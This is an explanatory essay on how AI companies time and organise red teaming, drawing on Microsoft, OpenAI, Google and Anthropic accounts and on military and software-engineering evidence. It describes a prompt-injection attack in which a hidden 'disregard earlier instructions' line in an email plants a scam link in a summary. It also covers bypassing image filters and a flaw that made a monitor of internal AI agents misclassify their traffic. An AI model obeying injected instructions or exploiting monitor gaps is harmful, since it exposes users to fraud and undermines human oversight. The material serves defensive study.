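# Embedding red teams in AI research and product teams: timing, feedback loops and how mitigations are agreed

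## What an AI red team does and where it can sit in a company

An AI red team is a group of people who try to make an AI system fail or cause harm so that they can report how they did it. The name comes from military war games, and computer security specialists took it up long before AI developers did. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) defines the practice broadly, as methodically probing a system "as an adversary would". The glossary entry *artificial intelligence red-teaming*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adds that the testing often happens in collaboration with the developers.

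How close that collaboration should be is an open question. A company can keep its red team separate from the people who build its models and products, place red teamers among them, or bring in outside testers. It can also involve any of these testers when an idea is first sketched out or a week before launch.

Specialists disagree about how much the term "red teaming" covers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that attacking a chatbot with clever prompts is more like stress testing than traditional red teaming in computer security. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) argues for a much wider meaning, in which red teaming is an exercise in critical thinking that also questions a project's assumptions, incentives and governance. The definition affects when a red team can start, because a team that only writes prompts has no work to do until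 a model exists.

### An assistant that reads email

Suppose a company adds an assistant to its email service to summarise customers' messages. The assistant runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge quantities of text to produce text in reply. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), an account of Microsoft's red team, describes an attack on such a product. A scammer sends the customer an email with a hidden instruction to disregard earlier instructions and display a particular link. Language models often fail to distinguish the company's instructions from the text they are summarising, so the scammer's link may appear in the summary. A customer who clicks on it may install malware or hand over private data. Security specialists call this kind of attack a prompt injection.

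A red teamer who finds the problem should record more than the email that worked. Microsoft's team records the system tested, the person the tester imitates, the steps of the attack, the weakness behind it and the impact on the victim. Bullwinkel and colleagues also imitate ordinary users who trigger a failure by accident, and they think a harmful output is probably worse in that case than when someone deliberately sought it.

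The blue team is the people who defend the system and build the fixes. NIST's *blue team* entry gives two older meanings from network security: a group that defends an organisation against mock attackers, and a group that examines a customer's network and recommends protections. In an AI company, the defenders may not be called a blue team. At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams have the resources to develop the fixes. Majumdar and colleagues would prefer a dedicated blue team that works with the red team throughout the life of a system. They think red teaming is a performance unless someone also tracks each finding, ranks it, fixes it and checks that the fix has not created a new problem.

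A mitigation is any change that lowers a risk. For the email assistant there are several candidates:

- The people who train the model could teach it to rank the company's instructions above anything it reads inside a message.
- Engineers could strip suspicious text from incoming mail before the model sees it.
- The product manager could decide that summaries will contain no links.

Bullwinkel and colleagues expect good defences against this attack to combine changes to the model with changes to the software around it. They also warn that a company must assume a model given untrusted text could produce any output. Some risk (the residual risk) therefore remains after every fix, and someone has to accept it or refuse to ship. Dealing with one hidden sentence in an email thus involves the trainers, the engineers and the product manager, who may well disagree about whose fix is cheapest.

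### Testing the model and testing the product

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes the model, which is the trained core, from the system, which combines one or more models with data inputs, hardware, software and an interface. A red teamer can test the model behind the email assistant by sending it text with hidden instructions and reading the replies. To test the whole system, the red teamer emails a test account and watches what the assistant does with its real filters, permissions and interface.

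The two tests can give opposite results. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) points out that components that are safe individually can be vulnerable in combination, and that engineers can build a secure system from insecure parts if they add the right controls. An assistant that has no links and cannot send mail could be safer than one with full access to the mailbox, even if its model is easier to manipulate. In one of Microsoft's cases, the red team broke into an AI video-processing service through an outdated piece of ordinary video software, a flaw that prompting the model would not have exposed. The service's developers updated the component and isolated it from the network. A red team that sits with the model trainers and never sees the finished product is likely to miss such problems.

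Red teaming also differs from benchmarking. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases with a scoring rule that measures failures somebody has already defined. Developers can easily run it on many models and compare the scores. Red teaming takes far more human effort, but as Bullwinkel and colleagues stress, it can find kinds of harm for which no benchmark exists yet. A benchmark for the email assistant might contain 500 messages with hidden instructions and count how many of those instructions the assistant follows. A red teamer might notice that the assistant also follows instructions in calendar invitations, which nobody had thought to include in the benchmark.

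Developers can turn a failure that red teamers find into a benchmark. Ahmad and colleagues describe how OpenAI did this for its image generator, DALL-E 3. Open-ended red teaming exposed gaps around misleading images, sexually explicit content and self-harm. OpenAI's staff used some of the red teamers' prompts as seeds to generate many more with the language model GPT-4, then used a GPT-4 classifier to check whether the system refused or adequately rewrote the offending requests. Such benchmarks are useful because developers can learn little from a single successful attack about how often attacks succeed. The same prompt may not work on the next attempt, so they need many trials to estimate the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that produce a failure. A red team that finds no failures has not proved much either. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*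 (2026) rates red teaming as effective at identifying vulnerabilities but acknowledges that red teams sometimes miss them.

### When testers can join

At the **research idea** stage, the team has a plan but no model. It is easy at this point to decide whether the assistant may act on a mailbox, by sending or deleting messages, or may only summarise it. Majumdar and colleagues recommend that red teamers ask at this stage whether the problem needs AI at all, and press the project's sponsors to state what the system must never do.

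The team then chooses its **training data**. At this stage it can still easily decide whether to delete harmful documents, rewrite them with an explanation of the danger, or label them as unsafe. In **main training**, the long and expensive run in which the model learns from most of that data, the team still has to decide when to introduce the safety material.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, tested that last decision. They trained small language models, with 1.7 billion parameters, on 600 billion tokens (fragments of words). Some models received rewritten harmful text and examples of refusals from the beginning, some after 20% of the run and some after 60%, while others were trained only on harmless text. Under ordinary text generation, the models that received the material after 20% or 60% were the safest straight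 after training, and those trained only on harmless text were the least safe. But when the researchers used a generation method that discards continuations likely to turn harmful, starting early worked best. Commercial models are far larger, and the experiment varied the timing of the data rather than of red teamers' involvement. Still, the results suggest that choices made during main training affect later safety, and advice given after the run cannot change those choices.

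In **safety post-training**, the next stage, developers teach the model to avoid harmful responses. They can easily add examples here, such as emails whose hidden instructions the model should ignore. Testing at this stage also raises policy questions. Ahmad and colleagues report that after a red-teaming campaign, teams often have to work out whether any existing rule covers a finding and, if none does, whether to write one or change the behaviour they want from the model.

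A **release candidate** is a version that will ship unless testing finds a reason not to ship it. Retraining is costly at this stage, but the company can still easily change who receives the assistant first, such as its own staff before its customers. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Patricia Paskov of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute describes a cycle of testing, fixing and more testing before developers decide whether to release the model. Microsoft's red team calls this kind of process a break-fix cycle.

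During **product integration**, engineers connect the model to mailboxes, filters and screens, and can decide in an afternoon whether links in a summary are clickable. A company that buys its model from another developer has little say over the training stages, so its red team has most influence during integration and when the product is still an idea.

During **use after release**, the company can still adjust its filters and the thresholds at which its monitoring raises an alarm. According to Ahmad and colleagues, testers can examine the full set of production safeguards only at this point, after customers have already had access. Developers who publish a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it work, lose much of this ability to make changes after release. Sinha and colleagues note that these developers cannot repair vulnerabilities in copies that other people hold.

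"Cheap" in this sequence refers to how much finished work a later change would undo, which is inferred, not measured. Sinha and colleagues advise teams to test design assumptions earlier in development because many well-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix. For example, researchers have spent over a decade studying images that fool classifiers and have made little progress. If nobody can stop such inputs from fooling the model, the remaining remedies are limits on what the assistant may do, and adding those undoes the least finished work while the design is still on paper.

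Ahmad and colleagues describe the drawbacks of red teaming early. Early versions of a model are harder to use and unrepresentative of the product, and the findings may be obsolete once developers add capabilities or safeguards. A red teamer who joins early can influence many decisions but has poor evidence about how the finished product will behave.

### Central, embedded and external teams

A central red team serves many research and product groups and reports to someone outside them. Embedded red teamers work inside or alongside one group during development. External assessors work for another organisation, even if they have a desk in the developer's office. The table lists the usual consequences of each position, though a company's own rules can change any of them.

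| | Central red team | Embedded red team | External assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Wide, but often by request for each project | Daily contact with staff, code and unfinished versions | Whatever the developer agrees to; often only the model's outputs |
| Independence | Same employer, different manager | Weakest where the product manager sets pay and priorities | Separate employer, but often dependent on the developer for fees and access |
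| Knowledge of the system | Compares many products, knows each less well | Deep knowledge of one product | Specialist expertise, little view of the internals |
| Power to get a fix made | Can go over a product group's head | Can raise problems while the design is still open | Can recommend, and can publish if the terms allow |

External assessors' biggest disadvantage has been limited access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) found that, as of December 2025, most could only send inputs to a model and read its outputs. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites studies suggesting that such testing detects too few risks, but notes that deeper access may create security problems for the developer.

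*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a three-week test in March 2026, in which one staff member of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, red-teamed part of the system that the AI developer Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. METR found that a change to a single setting caused the system to misclassify the agents' traffic, which made it much less likely that anyone would check that traffic. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. This was one short pilot, and the paper cites it in support of a practice it recommends. But the tester was not an Anthropic employee, which suggests that a developer can give testers an insider's view without employing them.

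Developers do not always grant full access. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that staff from four outside organisations would become "embedded assessors". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quoted a critic, Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale, who said that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to staff beyond a pre-approved list, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

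Having a separate employer does not guarantee independence. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) lists ways external assessors can lose it: fees from the company under test, reliance on repeat contracts, shares in the company, and the hope of a job there. It adds that research on financial auditing has found that such incentives bias findings in management's favour. An embedded red teamer may have most of these ties at once, since salary, shares and promotion can all come from the company whose product is under test. A central red team has the same employer, but it at least reports to a different manager from the product team.

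A red team in any of the three positions has no automatic power to get problems fixed, because the people who own the product are usually responsible for fixing it. Charnock and colleagues recommend that a developer make one senior employee formally accountable for responding to assessors' findings, and that serious unresolved concerns go to the board or another oversight body. Their recommendation is for outside assessors, but a company could apply it to its own red team.

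An embedded tester on the email project might learn that the link filter skips messages from known contacts, and get the filter changed the same day. After a year with the team, the tester may share its belief that known contacts are harmless, or may hesitate to file a report that would delay a colleague's launch. Working closely with a team helps testers understand and influence its work, but may weaken their independence. To weigh these effects, a company would need to know whether embedded testers find more serious failures and get more of them fixed than testers at a distance, and whether they still report failures that should stop a release.

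## The argument for early involvement and the record of older red teams

The main reason to place red teamers inside a project is that they can start early. While the project is still a plan, the project team can act on a finding by rewriting part of the plan. Later, engineers have built on each decision, managers have promised dates, and whoever championed the design has a reputation tied to it. A red team that arrives then may find the same flaw, but correcting it thoroughly would undo other people's work, so the project team is likely to choose a shallow fix that leaves the design unchanged.

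For the email assistant, a red teamer at the planning stage could persuade the team to keep links out of summaries. If the same person raises the problem a week before launch, when the advertisements already show clickable links, the team will probably add a filter that blocks known malicious addresses instead. A scammer can get around that filter by registering a new address.

This argument has two premises: corrections become more expensive with time, and people resist correcting a design they have invested in. Software researchers have measured how the cost of corrections changes over time. The evidence about resistance comes mainly from people who have run or advised red teams.

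Part of the argument for early involvement comes from *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a report by the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense. Staff of the Joint Forces Command, which tested new ways of fighting, told the board's task force that red teams needed to start sooner. They wanted criticism before the command had committed large sums "(and therefore egos / careers)" to a concept. In *Five Things Every Leader Should Know About Red Teaming*, Zenko (2025) similarly advises companies to test a decision as soon as there is a concept to evaluate. He is a partner in a consultancy that sells this kind of work, and he doesn't compare early and late teams. He also thinks organisations should save red teaming for their most novel and consequential choices, which is hard to reconcile with placing a permanent red teamer in every product group.

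The Defense Science Board agreed that organisations often call in a red team only after major problems arise, but it warned that a heavy-handed team that comes in too early may condemn a promising idea before anyone has developed it.

### A question for each stage

Majumdar and colleagues object to red teaming only what a company has already built. They divide the life of an AI system into seven stages and give the red team work in each. The table summarizes their questions and adds an example of each for the email assistant.

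| Stage | What the red team asks | Example for the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Inception | Does this problem need AI, and how could someone misuse the solution? | Would better sorting of mail serve customers as well? |
| Design | How might the parts interact unexpectedly, and can people monitor and control the result? | Can a summary display a link that the mail filter never checked? |
| Data | Whom do the data leave out, and could someone have planted harmful examples? | Do the training emails cover the languages customers use? |
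| Development | Could someone tamper with the code, the model or borrowed software? | Who can alter the program that opens attachments? |
| Deployment | If an update fails, does part of the system keep working? | Can customers still read their mail if the assistant crashes? |
| Maintenance | Would monitoring reveal a gradual decline in safety or accuracy? | Would anyone notice if the assistant began obeying more hidden instructions? |
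| Retirement | Which data and outdated assumptions will outlive the system? | Who deletes the stored summaries? |

Several of these questions need a lawyer, a security engineer or someone who knows the customers, while few need someone who is good at tricking a chatbot. Majumdar and colleagues want all of these people involved. They also say that what the team learns about the product's surroundings should decide what it tests in the model, and that a weakness in the model should lead to a new review of the whole product's risks.

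Majumdar and colleagues propose this scheme but report no trial of it. They describe no company that followed all seven stages, and they do not compare the scheme with testing only the finished product. They also concede that practices from computer security may not transfer to AI, whose behaviour is probabilistic and depends heavily on its social setting.

### Do late corrections cost more?

Many software engineers assume that mistakes become much more expensive to fix the longer they remain. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) traced nearly every citation for this belief to Barry Boehm's 1981 book *Software Engineering Economics* and related works. Boehm's chart, based on large systems of the 1970s, shows the cost of a correction rising about a hundredfold before delivery. Later support was often weaker than it looked. A 2004 report on NASA projects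 listed nine sources for the effect, but Menzies and colleagues found that only one contained real project data and four were fictitious examples.

They then tested the belief on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014. Most were small, with a median team of six people and a median length of 61 days. Developers logged their working time in minutes and recorded the phases in which each defect was introduced and removed. The researchers calculated the time to fix a defect by dividing the time spent on a task, such as a review or a test, by the number of defects the task removed. If the belief is right, defects introduced in the same phase should take far longer to fix when developers catch them late.

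| Where the mistake arose | Median minutes to fix at first review | At integration testing | At system testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 17 | 13 |
| Code | 10 | 14 | 13 |

The study found nothing close to a hundredfold rise, and an effect as large as Boehm's should have been obvious. The only statistically significant increase was for mistakes from the planning phase, which took a median of 8 minutes to fix in a requirements review and 24 minutes in unit testing. The other differences could be chance, because fix times varied widely. The data are also too noisy to show that delay has no effect on fix times. A mistake in the requirements took two and a half times as long to fix at integration testing as at first review, and a real effect of that size could have failed to reach statistical significance.

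All the projects used the Team Software Process, a method for planning and reviewing work that came from the employer of two of the researchers. Its reviews catch many mistakes early, so these teams may have had fewer expensive late defects than most. The data also stop before delivery to customers and do not distinguish trivial defects from serious ones.

Menzies and colleagues also timed developers' fixes without judging their quality, and they acknowledge that a quick fix may take the place of a sturdier one. This limit matters more for red teaming than the previous one, because the argument for early involvement holds that late findings get shallow fixes. Shallow fixes are fast, so a study of fix times could make late corrections look easy even if the argument is right.

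How far the result applies to AI depends on which part of the product needs correcting. The email assistant's link filter, screens and permissions are ordinary software, and engineers can probably change them late at a modest cost. But programmers can't stop the model from obeying hidden instructions by deleting a line of code. The developers have to train it further and then check that the new training has not made something else worse. If the fault lies in the data for main training, a full correction means repeating that training, which is the most expensive step.

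Menzies and colleagues allow for a similar exception, distinguishing the basic design of an aircraft carrier, where an early mistake may be too expensive to undo, from the smaller software projects on board, such as radar displays. By analogy, main training is more like the carrier's basic design, and the link filter is more like a radar display. The experiment by Sam and colleagues on when to introduce safety material during main training also suggests that some early choices have lasting effects. The difficulty of fixing problems later is therefore a good reason to consult red teamers before main training, but a weaker reason to have them watch every change to a filter.

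### Why older red teams failed

Majumdar and colleagues trace red teaming to a Prussian war game of 1812, in which red pieces stood for the enemy. In the 1980s the US National Security Agency began using independent evaluators to imitate attackers and test the security of classified computer systems.

In 2003 the Defense Science Board judged the Pentagon's record with red teams "mixed at best". Its task force counted devil's advocates and independent advisers as red teams, along with people who played the enemy. Most of the failures it listed came from being too close to the organisation or too far from it. A team can lose its independence to the bureaucracy or start guessing what its sponsor wants to hear. It can also be so remote from decisions, or have so little contact with the people it criticises, that they dismiss it as another outside critic. Some teams never received a clear objective,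 and others lost the trust of decision-makers by leaking their findings.

The task force's remedy was to combine independence with access. One of its examples is a Navy programme, begun in the early 1970s and still running three decades later, that looked for ways the Soviet Union might threaten American missile submarines. The red team had access to the submarine programme's details, stable funding and freedom to criticise. It answered to a senior official outside the submarine programme's management, who had the power to order corrections. In the terms used for AI companies, this was a central red team with an embedded team's access to the system.

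*Red Team* (Zenko, 2015) gives similar advice, based on a wider range of organisations, including intelligence agencies, police and businesses. The book draws on more than 200 interviews, according to a review by Cancian (2017), and on seventeen case studies, according to teaching notes from the Council on Foreign Relations. One of Zenko's six principles is that a red team should be "Outside and Objective, While Inside and Aware". Cancian takes this to mean that the team must stay clear of the organisation's groupthink but know its concerns well enough to present findings that people will accept.

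Another principle is that the boss must want the exercise, since a red team is useless if it is only there to justify a decision the boss has already made. Leaders must also act on bad news. Before the September 11, 2001 attacks, a red team at the US Federal Aviation Administration warned of critical security weaknesses, but the agency's leaders did not act.

Millennium Challenge 2002, a huge exercise run by the Joint Forces Command, shows how an organisation already committed to an idea can prevent a fair test of it. The opposing force defeated the American side with simple methods such as suicide boats and messages carried by runners. The Defense Science Board concluded that the organisers had promised the opposing force some freedom of action but orchestrated events in a way that ruled it out. Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002* reports that the command's own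 review conceded that it had constrained play so that the American side would win. The head of the command had publicly called the exercise "the key to military transformation" a month before the opposing force's senior mentor wrote up his criticisms in *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge* (2002). This commitment may explain why the organisers would not let the concept fail, though they could also have had practical reasons.

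These stories are persuasive partly because they were hand-picked. The Defense Science Board's examples of failure include the Japanese war games before the Battle of Midway in 1942. The presiding officer overruled the umpires when their rulings hurt the Japanese side. When someone asked how the carriers would respond to American carriers on their flank, the answer was vague, and that situation arose in the battle. But the task force knew who had won at Midway when it picked the example. It had no count of the plans that succeeded without a red team, or of the red teams whose warnings proved wrong. It even speculates about Pearl Harbor, where there was no red team, blaming Japanese planners for missing what a thorough one "might have suggested".

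Zenko's cases have the same weakness. A company can use case histories like these to learn some of the ways red teams fail and guard against them, but it cannot learn from them how common each failure is or whether teams brought in early do better than those brought in late.

### What the Pentagon's auditors found

Audits are a useful check on such stories because auditors do not choose their material to illustrate a lesson about red teams. *Better Reporting and Certification Processes Can Improve Red Teams' Effectiveness* (2012), by the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General, found that the Pentagon's cyber red teams had not reported vulnerabilities effectively and that the organisations they tested had not fixed all of them.

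The inspectors returned to the subject more than seven years later in *Followup Audit on Corrective Actions Taken by DoD Components* (2020). MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that the department still did not fix vulnerabilities consistently, in part because it had not assessed their effect on its missions or set aside resources for the repairs. According to Nextgov's *DOD’s Inconsistent Mitigation of Cyber Vulnerabilities Is a Waste, Pentagon’s Watchdog Says* (2020), the auditors also found that no organisation was responsible for making sure anyone acted on the red teams' findings.

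In one recommendation, the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General told the commander of US Southern Command to rank every unfixed vulnerability by risk, deal with the dangerous ones immediately, and enter any that had to wait in a plan the command had approved.

The audits did not compare early red teams with late ones, but starting earlier would not have supplied the missing owner, priorities or money. A company that moves its red team to the start of a project without deciding who must respond to its findings could end up with the same backlog.

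### Purple teaming and the loss of surprise

In computer security, some organisations try to shorten the time between finding a problem and fixing it through purple teaming, in which attackers (the red team) and defenders (the blue team) work side by side. On the email project, a red teamer might send a message with a hidden instruction while an engineer watches the filter's records. If the filter misses the message, the engineer adjusts it and the red teamer tries a variation, perhaps within the hour. With separate teams, the engineer might first learn of the problem from a report several weeks later.

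The objection to purple teaming is that it sacrifices surprise. If engineers know an attack is coming, the exercise can't show whether the company would have noticed it on an ordinary day. The filter may also end up suited to the habits of one red teamer, who may stop trying attacks that the engineers consider far-fetched. Real attackers have no reason to share the engineers' assumptions. According to the *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge*, the red commander in that exercise hid details of his plans even from the person playing his own side's supreme leader.

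The closest evidence on this trade-off comes from American missile defence, where the Defense Science Board found that red teams varied widely in how much contact they had with the defenders. Some had hardly any contact and described countermeasures an enemy might build, but their work tended to have little effect on the programme. In one long-running project, small groups of young officers and civilian engineers received no classified information about the defences and often built their countermeasures themselves. Several of these devices worked well enough for flight tests, but the Board's task force could not tell whether the project had much influence on the programme.

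Other missile-defence red teams looked for weaknesses in the defensive system itself, which required constant, detailed exchange with its builders. The task force had the impression that this cooperation was hard to achieve and sustain, despite good intentions. The agency's director had brought in a third group, a "white team", to keep the two sides talking. The task force did not count the weaknesses each kind of team found or the corrections that followed, so its comparison rests on informed impressions.

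The agency used close and distant teams at the same time, and an AI company could too. For example, a red teamer could spend months working with the engineers to improve the email assistant's filter, and someone who has never seen the filter could then attack the release candidate without warning.

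## Developers' accounts of when red teams join

Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have all published descriptions of how they red-team their AI. The companies' own employees wrote them and can describe work that outsiders never see, but they also choose what to leave out. The descriptions generally give more detail about how testers attack a system than about how a test gets started.

### Who decides what to test

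Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, at first to look for ordinary security flaws and ways to fool older kinds of machine-learning model. Bullwinkel and colleagues report that the team carried out more than 80 operations covering more than 100 generative AI products between 2021 and October 2024. These products included models offered through a cloud service, as well as assistants, plug-ins and apps that use a model. In 2021 the team worked mainly on application security. Since then it has increasingly looked for harmful content, such as hate speech or encouragement to self-harm, though it still tests for data theft and other security problems.

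The team plans an operation by working backwards from the possible damage. For the email assistant, it might start with a customer losing money to a scammer, then list the routes a scammer could take, including a hidden instruction in a message or an outdated program that opens attachments. The team narrows the list by considering what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model that cannot read Base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits, does not need testing with instructions in that code. A model that summarises patients' records deserves more attention than the same model in a creative-writing tool.

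According to Fabian and Rosenblatt (2026), in *How Google Does It*, Google's AI red team starts by defining who the attacker is, what they can do and what they want, and then works out a plausible route of attack. It takes ideas from Google's threat-intelligence staff, a separate red team that studies abusive content, and research at Google DeepMind. It tries to separate practical attacks from those still too theoretical to carry out.

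Fabian, who directs red teaming at Google, thinks attackers are rarely interested in a model on its own, except to steal it. In his experience, most AI security problems appear only after engineers have put the model into a product that can read sensitive information or take actions. If he is right, a security red team will find most problems during and after product integration. This is a weaker reason to delay testing for harmful content, because testers can look for hate speech as soon as a model produces text.

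At OpenAI, employees initially choose which areas outside testers should examine, because they have seen the early test results and know which new abilities the developers expect. Ahmad and colleagues recommend giving each area a starting question about what could go wrong, who would suffer and who would be responsible. OpenAI then decides whom to invite based on the areas. For GPT-4 it gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act autonomously, whereas for the image generator DALL-E 3 it was more concerned with misleading pictures and bias.

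Outside testers can add to the list once they start. An internal red team may also test first to guide them, or do all the testing if legal or commercial secrecy makes it impractical to let outsiders in. Starting with employees saves time, but outsiders then usually arrive after employees have defined the problem. OpenAI partly addresses this by giving testers open-ended instructions when it wants them to find new risks.

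Bullwinkel and colleagues do not explain whether a product group has to request a test or the red team picks its own targets, and Fabian and Rosenblatt do not explain this for Google either. This matters for timing because a product manager who has to request a test can put it off until the week before launch, while a red team that picks its own targets could join at the design stage.

### What testers receive

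OpenAI's outside testers may get a model at any of four points in its development. Ahmad and colleagues compare what a company can learn at each.

| Version under test | What the findings can inform | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| No safety measures yet | The first round of safety post-training, and the developers' view of the model's underlying abilities | Staff may have to prepare a special version, which is often hard to use |
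| Some safety measures in the model | Further post-training and the first filters around the model | Safer or less safe than the version customers will get |
| Safety measures in the model and the surrounding system | Whether these defences withstand attack | May lack the monitoring and enforcement that customers' accounts will have |
| Released product | Whether all the defences work together | Customers already have access |

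The way testers reach the model also affects what they find. OpenAI has given some testers API access, which lets them send prompts automatically. Others have used the intended product, which comes closest to a customer's experience. A third option is a testing screen that shows several responses side by side, with set questions about them. On the email project, a tester with API access could try thousands of hidden instructions overnight, but only someone using the real mailbox would notice that a suspicious link appears as blue, clickable text.

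Testers also receive written guidance, which can describe the model's known abilities and weaknesses, its existing safeguards, the areas OpenAI most wants them to cover and how to record results. In a more structured campaign, OpenAI specifies the threats in advance and tells testers how to present their findings.

Anthropic gives its own testers several versions of the same model. Its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a safety report published with the model in February 2025, lists six: an early version with minimal further training, two trained to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests, two release candidates and the final model. The versions that do not refuse help testers find out what the model can do, since a refusal can conceal dangerous knowledge. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team, which studies risks such as help with biological weapons and cyberattacks, had access well before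 the release candidate. It evaluated the model and wrote a report, which a separate internal team then criticised. Both documents went to the executives responsible for the decision.

Google's AI red team sometimes has to break into an internal system before it can attack an AI product, and the company's traditional red team may help it do so. The testers have few limits on what they can target, but they must stay within systems that Google's parent company, Alphabet, owns and manages. They can't bribe or threaten anyone, and they must never touch real customers' data. For the email assistant, they would create artificial accounts and fill them with invented messages.

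Google's red team also keeps a detailed log of everything it does. During an exercise, the log helps the blue team distinguish a colleague's attack from a real one. Afterwards, the two teams use it to see which of the red team's actions the blue team detected and which it missed. Google can thus keep some of the surprise that purple teaming gives up and still show the blue team where it failed.

Microsoft uses "purple teaming" more loosely, to mean repeated rounds of red teaming, measurement and mitigation. Attackers and defenders could complete these rounds without ever sitting in the same room, so Microsoft's use of the term is not evidence that it embeds red teamers.

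### Two weeks with phi-4

Few of these accounts give the length of a test. An exception is Microsoft's account of phi-4, a fairly small language model completed in late 2024. The company's AI red team, which the model's developers described as independent, spent two weeks testing it. The testers imitated both ordinary users and attackers, using single questions and longer conversations.

The testers found that phi-4 behaved much like Microsoft's earlier Phi-3 models, which had gone through repeated break-fix cycles. They still identified several risky behaviours, and the developers responded with further rounds of safety post-training. The model resisted deliberate attacks well, including harmful requests in disguised text and attempts to manipulate it over several messages. The testers also generated strings of characters designed to defeat the safety training of one Phi-3 model, but these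 did not work on phi-4.

The red team therefore joined late in development but before release, when the developers had a working model with some safety training and could still retrain it. The developers do not report how many risky behaviours the red team found, or whether the same team returned to check the corrections. They thought that phi-4 needed more red teaming, across a broader range of situations, than two weeks had allowed.

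### What goes back to the developers

At Microsoft, the red team finds problems, product teams fix them, and partner teams run the standard safety benchmarks. Microsoft calls red teaming the first step, before measuring and managing a risk. This means the first step in the safety work on a product, and the red team may well begin when the product is nearly complete.

This division leaves the red team free to look for unfamiliar kinds of harm. But a product team needs to know more than that an attack worked once. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that a single harmful response leaves it unclear how likely the failure is, why it happened, and whether the response is harmful under the company's policy. In ordinary computer security, by contrast, an attack usually works the same way each time and engineers can explain it.

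The red team sometimes does some of the measuring itself. When it tested an image generator for gender bias, it wrote prompts about people such as a secretary and a boss without specifying their gender, ran each prompt 50 times, and labelled the people in the pictures by hand. That result is more useful to a product team than one stereotyped picture, which could have occurred by chance.

The red team also needs help judging its findings on specialised subjects. Microsoft's testers use AI models to spot hate speech in responses, but they have relied on outside specialists for material they could not assess themselves. They have been working with psychologists, sociologists and doctors on guidelines for conversations with people in mental distress, which separate acceptable responses from risky ones and rank the possible harms by severity. Without such guidelines, the product team might receive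 a finding whose severity nobody knows how to judge.

OpenAI asks outside testers to submit each prompt with the response it produced, or the full conversation. Testers usually add the type of harm, a rating of the risk and their reasons for that rating. Ahmad and colleagues give several examples of what OpenAI's staff did with these reports:

- Testers of the image generator DALL-E 2 found that they could get sexual pictures past its defences by naming things that look similar to what they wanted. OpenAI strengthened the defences before release.
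- Testers discovered that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text in forms such as Base64. OpenAI then built further tests in which one model encoded a message and another tried to decode it.
- While testing the speech feature of GPT-4o, red teamers found that the model sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's own voice. The findings helped OpenAI to develop safeguards and a test that detects when the model departs from its assigned voice.

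In all three cases the finding led to a change or a new test. But OpenAI selected the examples and doesn't say how many reports led to neither. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and the company may disagree about what behaviour is acceptable, but they don't describe a way for a tester to appeal.

Google's red team assesses the impact of its attacks and shares the results with the relevant teams as stories of how each attack unfolded. Fabian and Rosenblatt say these stories inform development and spending on security. A story is probably easier for a product manager to follow than a list of prompts, but an engineer who has to reproduce the failure would also want the log.

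### Why some testers keep their prompts secret

Giving developers every successful attack makes the problems easier to fix, but it can make those attacks useless as a test. Google DeepMind tries to avoid this by running two kinds of safety test on its Gemini models. According to its technical reports, the developers run their own tests throughout training to see whether the model is getting safer. Evaluators outside the development team run a separate set, which Google calls assurance evaluations, to inform decisions about release. The developers receive only the general findings from these evaluations and never see the prompts.

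Suppose the evaluators of the email assistant have 500 messages containing hidden instructions, and the assistant obeys the instructions in 60 of them. If the developers receive those 60 messages, they can train the model to ignore those instructions. The next test might then show no failures, even though the assistant would still obey a new message with slightly different wording. Whoever decides on the release would be relying on a score that greatly overstates how much the product has improved.

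If the evaluators report only that the assistant often obeys instructions in calendar invitations, the developers have to write their own examples and look for a general solution. The 500 messages remain a fair test of whether they found one.

The secrecy also has drawbacks. Developers cannot reproduce a failure they have not seen, and they may waste days on the wrong cause. They also can't object if an evaluator has marked a harmless response as a failure. A held-out set becomes less useful over time, since developers learn a little more about its contents from each summary. After enough rounds they could be training for the test without having read any of it, so the evaluators need to write new prompts from time to time.

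OpenAI turns red teamers' prompts into reusable tests, which show whether a known failure has come back. Developers already know about the failure, so there is little reason to hide the prompt from them. A company can have both reusable tests and hidden ones by giving developers some examples of each problem and keeping others for the evaluators.

An embedded red teamer is well placed to supply the open examples, because the developers can ask questions and try a correction the same day. But the same person is a poor choice to guard the held-out set, since months of discussing weaknesses with the developers have probably revealed much of what it contains, even if the developers have never seen a prompt from it.

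### Testing moves into training and internal use

Companies have long promised to evaluate models before release and, to some extent, during training. An early version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for severe risks, called for tests of dangerous abilities at least every time effective training compute doubled. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared three developers' policies and found that they typically scheduled evaluations during training and both before and after deployment.

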